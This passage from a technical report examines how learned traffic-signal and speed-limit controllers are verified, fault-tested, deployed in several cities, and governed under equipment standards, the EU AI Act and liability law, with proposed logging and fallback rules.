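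Checking every piece becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Cutting every input range in half once gives 16 pieces for a network with four inputs, but 262,144 for one with eighteen, the number Kwesiga and colleagues used at their single junction. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that the work grows exponentially in the worst case. In their comparison, verifiers that use fast approximate bounds handled far more cases than exact verifiers.

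Signal policies are small by current standards. The Atlanta policy has 192 hidden units, in layers of 64 and 128. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) analysed networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 125 hidden units in five layers of 25. Verifying a signal policy's individual decisions over modest ranges of inputs therefore looks feasible, but none of the studies discussed here has done it.

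*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) uses decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions and are easier to verify than neural networks. Each end point of the tree covers a set range of values for each input, so a program can check every end point. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), on heating and cooling in buildings, verified two of its three criteria this way and corrected faulty end points directly, but could only estimate the third by random sampling. An engineer could correct a signal policy just as easily, though the tree may control traffic less well than the network it replaces.

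### Properties that depend on traffic

Proving that a policy makes a sensible decision despite any small reading error doesn't show that it will keep a queue from growing over an hour. To prove anything about the hour, a verifier needs a model of how cars arrive and leave, and the proof is only as good as that model. The aircraft study first established which advice the network could give in each small region of situations, then used a model of how the aircraft move to calculate the highest probability of reaching a dangerous situation.

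In *Specification and Verification of Distributed Embedded Systems*, Ölveczky and Meseguer (2010) used model checking to prove properties of a whole junction, though with hand-written rules rather than a learned policy. Lockheed Martin supplied the requirements. Model checking explores every sequence of events that a model allows. In this model, cars, pedestrians and emergencies can appear at any moment, and devices can fail.

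The checks established that cars could never legally drive in both directions at once. With one faulty device and no emergencies, cars and pedestrians never had conflicting signals. With no failures and no emergencies, a pedestrian was always walking within 15 time units, but the program found a counterexample for 14. An emergency in the model can last indefinitely, so a pedestrian may also wait indefinitely. Guaranteeing a maximum wait therefore requires a maximum length for each preemption and a minimum gap before the next one. The reported checks don't combine a failed device with an emergency.

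Writing the requirements precisely exposed a contradiction. One rule allowed a green for cars only if cars were waiting or if it delayed nobody else. Another limited a pedestrian's wait to five minutes. Since pedestrians crossed alongside the cars, someone on a street with no cars could have waited forever. Ölveczky and Meseguer changed the first rule so that it also allowed a green when a pedestrian was waiting.

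| Property | What the proof rests on | Needs a traffic model? |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting greens | The table of phase pairs | No |
| Full minimum greens and clearance times | The controller's timers | No |
| A longest possible wait for a green | Limits on green time, skipped phases and preemption | No |
| The same choice despite a small counting error | The policy's network | No |
| An ambulance passes without stopping | Queue length, drivers' reactions, detection distance | Yes |
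| Queues never block the previous junction | Arrivals and departures | Yes |

Proofs for the first three rows don't need to examine the learned policy, provided that the fixed rules apply whatever it outputs. *Modeling and Verification of Agent based Adaptive Traffic Signal* (2012) points out that model checking in general verifies a model of the system. These proofs also describe a model, so they can't catch a yellow time mistyped in the real controller.

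### How many emergency requests to test

Where no proof is available, the evidence has to come from counting failures. Suppose each emergency request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests fail, this chance must be at most 5 percent when p is 0.001:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995

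An agency therefore needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. Ten junctions with five requests a day each produce 50 a day, so the test takes 60 days. A single junction would need more than a year and a half. Failures lengthen the test:

| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Days at ten junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 95 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126 |

The agency has to choose the row before the test. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 4,750 requests, a system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. A good system can also fail the test by chance, since one that fails only once in 10,000 requests still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000.

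The weakest assumption is that requests fail independently of one another. If one junction has the wrong preemption plan for its northern approach, every request from the north fails there and none fails elsewhere. The ten junctions together may pass the test, but each has supplied only 300 requests, enough at best to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more. A software update also restarts the count, unless the agency can show that the update doesn't affect the emergency response.

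Bench testing is quicker. If each simulated ambulance takes two minutes, including the recovery afterwards, 3,000 requests take 100 hours. The requests should arrive at random times, from every approach and with different queues, because repeating one easy case doesn't test the harder ones. The bench leaves out the radio link and the crew, so it can replace only part of the 60 days.

### Testing faults together

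Faults that are minor on their own can be serious in combination. Suppose a system uses the queue length to decide when to turn the light green for an ambulance. In the earlier example, the ambulance needs 450 metres of warning with ten cars waiting and 120 metres with none. If the detector has failed and the system assumes an empty road, it turns the light green when the ambulance is 120 metres away, and the ambulance loses about 22 seconds behind the queue. Reports from connected cars could reveal the queue, but if only 3 percent of cars are connected, there is a 74 percent chance that none of the ten is.

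The table shows which combinations the studies discussed here have tested with learned controllers. A dash means that none of them did.

| Detectors | Connected vehicles | No emergency request | Emergency request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Not used | Kwesiga and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | EMVLight; VLMLight |
| Noisy, dead or short-range | Not used | Rodrigues and Azevedo; Al Rafi and colleagues | – |
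| Not used | Some or all | Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues; Ducrocq and Farhi; CVLight | – |
| Working | Some | – | – |
| Noisy, dead or short-range | Some | – | – |

Even in the covered cells, the testing is narrower than it looks. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), which also belongs in the top left cell, reported 34 percent less delay than with an actuated signal at one simulated junction. It tested robustness by raising and lowering demand by 15 percent, a much milder disturbance than a football match or a closed lane.

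An agency could fill the gaps with a modest set of levels:

- **Detectors:** all working, one lane dead, one approach dead, one loop stuck on, and noisy counts.
- **Connected share:** 0, 3, 10 and 30 percent.
- **Emergency requests:** none, one from the quiet side street, one that arrives a second after a phase change begins, and two from crossing roads.

These levels make 80 combinations. Testing each at three levels of demand, with ten random one-hour runs per level, requires 2,400 simulated hours. That would take about an hour and a half at the speed of the cluster that trained the LemgoRL policy, but 100 days on a single hardware bench. It therefore makes sense to run everything in software and repeat only the worst dozen combinations on the bench, which would take five days at ten one-hour runs each.

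The comparison should include the junction's existing actuated signal and preemption plan, tested with the same faults. A learned policy that delays an ambulance by 22 seconds when a detector fails is a poor choice if the existing plan, which starts at a fixed distance regardless of detector readings, would delay it by only five.

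## Field use, standards and legal duties

Several systems sold as artificial intelligence now run real traffic lights. In some, a trained policy selects which traffic gets a green light, while in others a trained model only detects vehicles and people, and software with hand-written rules selects the green.

| Site | On the street | What chooses the green | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|
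| Greater Manchester, England | From early 2020 | Learned policy | The vendor |
| Lemgo, Germany | Project from 2020 to 2022 | Learned policy | The institute that built it |
| Ten junctions in a Chinese city | Six-week test, described in 2025 | Timing plans from a trained language model, after human approval | The developers |
| San Anselmo, California | Since August 2025 | Search among allowed plans | The vendor, then the town |
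| San Francisco | July and August 2021 | Hand-written points rule | The city's transport agency |
| Highway 68, California | Since May 2026 | Adaptive software; the agencies do not say whether its rule is learned | The agencies, partly from vendor data |

### Manchester and Lemgo

VivaCity, a British sensor company, first let its learned controller run a junction in early 2020 and extended control to three neighbouring junctions in Salford that September (Traffic Technology Today, 2020). *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes training such a policy for a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, using the traffic simulator SUMO calibrated with three and a half months of camera data. Once the minimum green has passed, the policy decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the current stage or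 change to the other. An emulated signal controller enforces the minimum greens and clearance times.

The training model had no pedestrians and no maximum green, and a street installation has to allow for both.

VivaCity reports that its street trials cut journey time through a junction by 23 percent on average. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, in Highways News, gives a later company figure of 30 percent on key routes, which does not cover other routes. The company reported a smaller benefit in Cambridge, a second trial city. Its chief executive told Connecting Cambridgeshire that journey times for motor traffic there were similar to those under a recalibrated version of MOVA, the usual British adaptive system for single junctions. Part of the gain elsewhere may therefore have come from replacing old settings.

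The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA ran the project in Lemgo that produced the LemgoRL simulator. Its *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) calls the project the first use of reinforcement learning at a real junction anywhere, but VivaCity's controller was already running in early 2020, when the Lemgo project was only starting. The waiting times given earlier for Lemgo come from the simulator and were not measured on the street.

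German work since then has mostly gone back to simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* tested a policy for a street in Bremerhaven in a simulator from June 2024 to December 2025, with a separate safety controller around the policy. Eckel (2025) described a simulated network for Ingolstadt in *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* and expected a street test soon.

### A language model that writes signal plans

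Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained a small language model to choose signal phases and installed it on the traffic platform of an unnamed Chinese city, where it covers ten junctions that serve more than 55,000 drivers a day. Each day a forecasting program predicts the next day's traffic from the past 30 days, the language model turns the forecast into a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it runs. The model controls the lights live only during incidents, under supervision. Zou and colleagues say that regulation and safety rules make fully automatic control infeasible.

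For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between the model and manual control. The developers measured queues on weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3 percent, and the maximum from 50.3 to 48.1, or 4.4 percent. Alternating weeks is better than a single before-and-after comparison because weather and season affect both systems. However, each system ran for only about 15 weekdays. If the average queue varies by 10 percent from day to day, then by the sample-size formula used earlier for ambulance trips, 15 days each is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percent.

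The results don't cover crashes, detector faults or emergency calls on the street. In an offline test with 200 written incident reports, the model agreed with the traffic managers' recorded response in 85 percent of cases and disagreed on about 30. The answer key is also flawed. For a pedestrian struck on the northbound crosswalk, it lists a green for left turns from the north and south as correct, which could send cars towards the victim. The incident mode therefore needs human supervision.

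### Learned cameras in San Anselmo

The Hub junction in San Anselmo has had a new controller since August 2025. According to U.S. DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), cameras track cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions. Up to ten times a second, the software simulates the traffic and picks the best timing from the allowed plans. The maker, Roundabout Technologies, describes the same method on *Roundabout Technologies*, a page published by its investor, Y Combinator. Because the software chooses timings by search, the learned part of the system is the perception of road users.

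U.S. DOT lists a reduction of about 30 percent in time spent at the junction. That figure matches the vendor's initial analysis of peak hours, and a town official called the data imperfect in Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*. The town is repeating its traffic study to get a fair comparison. Its public works director gave a lower figure, about 25 percent between 4 and 6 pm, in KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*.

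The town also reports saving about 90 hours per day across 65,000 vehicles, or about five seconds per vehicle. If that were a 30 percent cut in delay, the average delay before would have been only about 17 seconds. That seems too low for the county's most congested junction, so the two figures probably cover different hours.

The cameras are also used for safety. *Why Traffic Signals Need Richer Detection Inputs*, a 2026 presentation by Pradhan, one of the company's founders, describes a longer all-red interval when a cyclist is still crossing, protection for pedestrians on the crosswalk, and signal changes timed to avoid catching drivers too close to the intersection to stop comfortably.

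### Missed detections in San Francisco

The fullest public account of faults comes from San Francisco's test on 3rd Street, described in the *Connected Corridor Proof of Concept Project Final Report* (2025) by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. At ten junctions, laser sensors (LiDAR) fed data to a hand-written rule. The rule multiplied each road user's waiting time by a priority value and gave the next green to the highest score. The value was 2,400 for a tram or light-rail train and 5.5 for a car on a side street, so a train that had waited one second outranked a side-street car that had waited seven minutes.

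The sensors sometimes missed waiting road users, and the agency lists sunlight, reflections from glass buildings and vibration from trains as possible causes. In response, the team called each neglected phase every 240 seconds, whether or not the sensors detected anyone, and capped the side-street wait at four minutes. It first ran the system for 30 minutes, then for one hour, two hours and a full day, with staff watching the shorter runs at the junctions.

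A planned week of operation ended after three days, on 4 August 2021, because several trains could not request preemption at one junction. Staff replaced a logic board but found no obvious cause. The push buttons that firehouses use to preempt nearby signals worked in a test, but the agency could not measure emergency response times.

Trains' average delay at red lights fell from 60 seconds to 16. The share of pedestrians who could cross without waiting fell from about 70 to 50 percent. In one summary table, cars were slightly more likely to arrive on green, but in the agency's own counts, the share of cars that had to stop rose from 24.5 to 25.7 percent. No collisions occurred in the three days before or the three days after, but these periods are too short to show anything about safety.

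### The Highway 68 pilot

Caltrans, California's transport department, announced in *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) that nine signals between Monterey and Salinas would switch to adaptive control on 4 May 2026 for a five-year pilot. The supplier, Miovision, set limits on the timings with input from Caltrans. The Transportation Agency for Monterey County (TAMC) pays for the pilot. The table, from TAMC's *SR68 Corridor Operations & Safety Evaluation* (2026), gives delay per vehicle in seconds.

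| Traffic | Peak | 6–10 April | 11–15 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, westbound | Morning | 62.0 | 56.8 | −5.2 |
| Main road, eastbound | Afternoon | 60.4 | 54.3 | −6.1 |
| Side streets | Morning | 55.4 | 65.6 | +10.2 |
| Side streets | Afternoon | 46.3 | 74.1 | +27.9 |

Whether drivers gained overall depends on how many use the side streets. In the afternoon, each side-street driver lost 4.6 times as much as each eastbound driver gained, so if side-street traffic exceeds about 22 percent of eastbound traffic, the total loss is greater than the eastbound gain. The April figures are also an unreliable baseline because Caltrans had resumed testing the adaptive system on 24 March.

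In the summer data in TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project Update* (2026), morning delays on the side streets rose by 10 to 55 percent at seven of the eight junctions with figures and fell by 20 percent at the eighth. Of the 25 complaints that drivers had sent in 2026, 20 were about side streets and left turns.

The vendor's cameras feed the controller and also supply much of the data used to evaluate it. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026) declared the vendor's data valid in May, after comparing them with test drives. For westbound traffic in the morning, the test drives showed a saving of 4 minutes and the vendor's data showed 4 minutes 20 seconds. In the afternoon, the test drives showed a westbound saving of 2 minutes 6 seconds and the vendor's data showed 3 minutes. In June, Caltrans reported erratic vehicle counts and put the accuracy of the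 data under review. Caltrans also had to rewire the inputs in the old cabinets, and the local maintenance team lacked the expertise to troubleshoot the new equipment.

The pilot may never show whether the new signals make the corridor safer. The corridor had 106 crashes at junctions from 2021 to 2025. A 20 percent cut would mean about 85 over the next five years. The difference of 21 is one and a half times its standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 106 + 85), so chance could easily explain it. Counting near misses and red-light running would give an answer sooner. TAMC planned its next evaluation for the autumn, with schools back in session, according to Monterey County Weekly.

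### Learned speed limits in Nashville

The best-documented learned road controller in service sets speed limits, not traffic signals. Since 8 March 2024 it has chosen the limits every 30 seconds, day and night, for 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the policy in a simulator with eight gantries, tested it on 34, and ran it in shadow operation on live sensor data before connecting it to the signs (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*).

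The software works upstream from the last gantry and applies four safeguards:

- **Step limit:** A mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream. If that gantry shows 40, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50.
- **Speed matching:** If the policy picks 30 while traffic moves at 43 mph, the software posts 50, the next multiple of ten above the traffic speed, provided the step limit allows it. A similar rule replaces a limit of 70 in dense traffic.
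- **Legal maximum:** Where the road's limit is 55 or 65, the software never posts more.
- **No single bumps:** If three neighbouring gantries would show 30, 60 and 50, the software changes the 60 to 30.

The traffic centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them. The program fills in missing sensor values from other readings.

The researchers report that the policy's choice stood without intervention up to 98 percent of the time. That figure excludes the ten gantries with a lower legal maximum and includes the many hours when traffic flows freely and 70 is the obvious choice. The share was 86.6 percent at the eastbound afternoon peak, and the daily averages with all gantries included were 81 percent westbound and 87 percent eastbound. These figures measure how often the policy obeyed the rules, but they don't show whether its limits helped anyone, and the paper gives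 no results for crashes or travel time.

A signal controller could be installed in the same order and with the same double check, but its bad choices would have more effect because nearly every driver obeys a red light. The researchers assumed in training that only 5 percent of drivers comply with the posted limits, so a badly chosen limit has little effect.

### What the equipment standards cover

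NEMA TS 2, a standard from the American manufacturers' association, covers the signal cabinet's controller, malfunction management unit, detectors and load switches. It requires equipment to work between −34 and 74°C and prescribes how the controller times phases and responds to inputs. The standard is voluntary, but agencies make it binding by writing it into purchase contracts. In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including their response to conflicting greens, and EN 50556 covers the whole signal installation. Countries add their own rules, such as Germany's RiLSA guidelines.

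These standards address unsafe displays. They do not prescribe how a program outside the controller should choose which phase to call, so a cabinet can meet all of them while the policy controlling it keeps a side street waiting for an hour. The usual acceptance checks also assume fixed logic.

| Check | Why it works for fixed logic | What it misses in a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test of each function | The manual gives the correct output for each input | Mistakes in traffic states that nobody tested |
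| Engineer's approval of the timing sheet | The sheet contains the settings that decide the greens | The network's weights, which nobody can read as timings |
| Approval of each firmware version | Behaviour changes only with the version or the settings | Retraining, which changes the choices and leaves the firmware alone |
| Detector fault alarm | The controller has a set response to a failed detector | The policy's response to a false zero |

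Long approval periods are also a practical problem for controllers that are retrained often. SFMTA typically tests new signal hardware and software for 12 months before wider use. If a vendor retrained its policy every month, the approved version would always be a year behind the latest one.

### Signals under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act covers a learned policy but not an ordinary actuated signal. The heaviest duties for permitted systems apply to listed high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic.

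It is debatable whether a learned signal policy is a safety component under the Act, which defines the term to include any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A vendor can argue that its policy only distributes delay, because the controller and the malfunction management unit prevent conflicting greens. A recital supports this argument by describing safety components as protective parts that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. However, a policy that fills a junction with stopped cars or delays an ambulance endangers people even when every signal display is legal.

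Planning for the second reading seems safer, especially if the policy handles emergency vehicles. A camera that lengthens the all-red for a cyclist is more clearly high-risk, because that is a safety function. A system like San Anselmo's, if sold in Europe, could therefore be high-risk because of its cameras, even though its timing rule isn't learned.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category to 2 December 2027. An agency should confirm in the EU's Official Journal that the amendment is in force before relying on the later date, because the duties already apply under the 2024 text. Systems installed before the start date get more time, but under the 2024 text those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August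 2030 even if they are unchanged.

The provider, normally the vendor, has to supply most of the evidence:

- a risk assessment that it keeps up to date throughout the system's life;
- training and test data that represent the place of use, such as a junction with that city's drivers and demand;
- technical documentation, automatic event logs and instructions for use;
- stated levels of accuracy, and proof that the system tolerates errors and faults;
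- a design that lets a person monitor and stop it.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a road-traffic system checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to inspect the policy first. The Act sets no performance thresholds, such as a maximum failure rate for emergency requests, so an agency that wants one must put it in the contract. The operator, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to supervise, and keep the logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider generally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, or 10 if somebody died.

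### Who answers for a failure

In the United States, the federal manual on traffic control devices makes the public agency responsible for the signals on its roads. People injured at a junction sue under state law, which often gives agencies immunity for planning decisions but less protection for poor maintenance. An agency could therefore face more legal risk from a detector that staff knew was broken than from its decision to buy a learned controller. The vendor may be liable for a defective product, and the contract determines how much of the agency's costs the vendor must repay.

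The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, and it remains liable for defects caused by updates or learning under its control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

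A city that retrains a vendor's policy on its own traffic data could take over the vendor's legal duties without realizing it. Under the directive, whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems.

Responsibility is hard to assign when several organizations share the work. On Highway 68, a county agency pays, the state operates the signals, and the vendor supplies the software and helped set its limits. If an ambulance there waited 40 seconds at a red light, the cause might be a missed request, a wrong setting, a dead camera or a bad choice by the software. Nobody could prove which it was without records of what the controller received and did during the wait.

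### What to record and when to switch back

Modern signal controllers can time-stamp and record every light change, detector call and preemption call. Agencies turn these records into automated performance measures, the subject of the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). A learned policy needs additional records for each decision: its version, the readings it received and their age, the choices the mask removed, the phase it requested and the phase the lights showed. At one kilobyte per decision, a junction with one decision every ten seconds produces 8.6 megabytes a day, or about 1.6 gigabytes in six months.

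These records have to continue through upgrades. In San Francisco, the firmware that let outside software send commands to the controllers also broke the link to the old central system, which had automatically reported communication errors and faulty transit loops.

The Nashville figures suggest that an alarm based on the share of decisions the safety rules override would be useful. If the rules normally override 2 percent of a policy's 360 decisions an hour, or about seven, random variation would rarely take the count above 15. An hour with 25 overrides therefore means that the traffic, the sensors or the software has changed. The alarm should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, because overrides are more common at rush hour.

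For the invented junction, an agency might use these triggers to return to actuated or fixed-time control:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Request for conflicting phases | Switch back at once; an engineer must find the cause before the policy returns |
| Readings more than 10 seconds old | Switch back until fresh data have arrived for five minutes |
| More dead detectors than the tests covered | Switch back until somebody repairs them |
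| Queues beyond the training range for five minutes | Switch back until they shrink |
| Anyone waiting more than four minutes | Serve that phase; switch back if it happens twice in a day |
| Emergency request without a green in the expected time | Switch back and compare the records with the vehicle's own |
| Crash in the junction | Save the records and switch back until a person has reviewed them |

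The delays before the policy resumes control prevent the signal from switching between two controllers every few minutes. Staff who can reach the cabinet at night must also know how the system works, and Highway 68 shows that an agency can't assume they do.

### Approving a retrained policy

A retrained policy can behave very differently from the previous one in rare situations, even if their average delay is the same. An agency should therefore treat each retrained policy as a new product version and keep the previous one ready to reload.

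The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider defined and assessed in advance. A provider could use this exemption by fixing the inputs, the mask, the sources of training data and the pass marks at the start, so that only the weights change. If a new version needs an extra camera or starts handling ambulances, the provider has to repeat the assessment.

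The easiest check is to replay saved readings through the old and new versions of the controller. One junction produces about 259,000 decisions a month. If the versions differ on 4 percent of them, engineers have about 10,000 cases to review and can concentrate on those that occurred at night, just after a preemption or while a detector was out. The new version then has to repeat the fault tests and a period of shadow operation before engineers switch it on gradually, as in San Francisco.

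A final comparison on the street could alternate the old and new versions by week, as the Chinese trial did with manual control. If delay varies by 10 percent from day to day, detecting a 5 percent deterioration takes about 63 weekdays with each version, or about 25 weeks in all. A vendor that retrains every month would replace the new version before the comparison ended. The agency must then either have the vendor retrain less often or accept that it can detect only large deteriorations on the street and must rely on simulation to find smaller ones.
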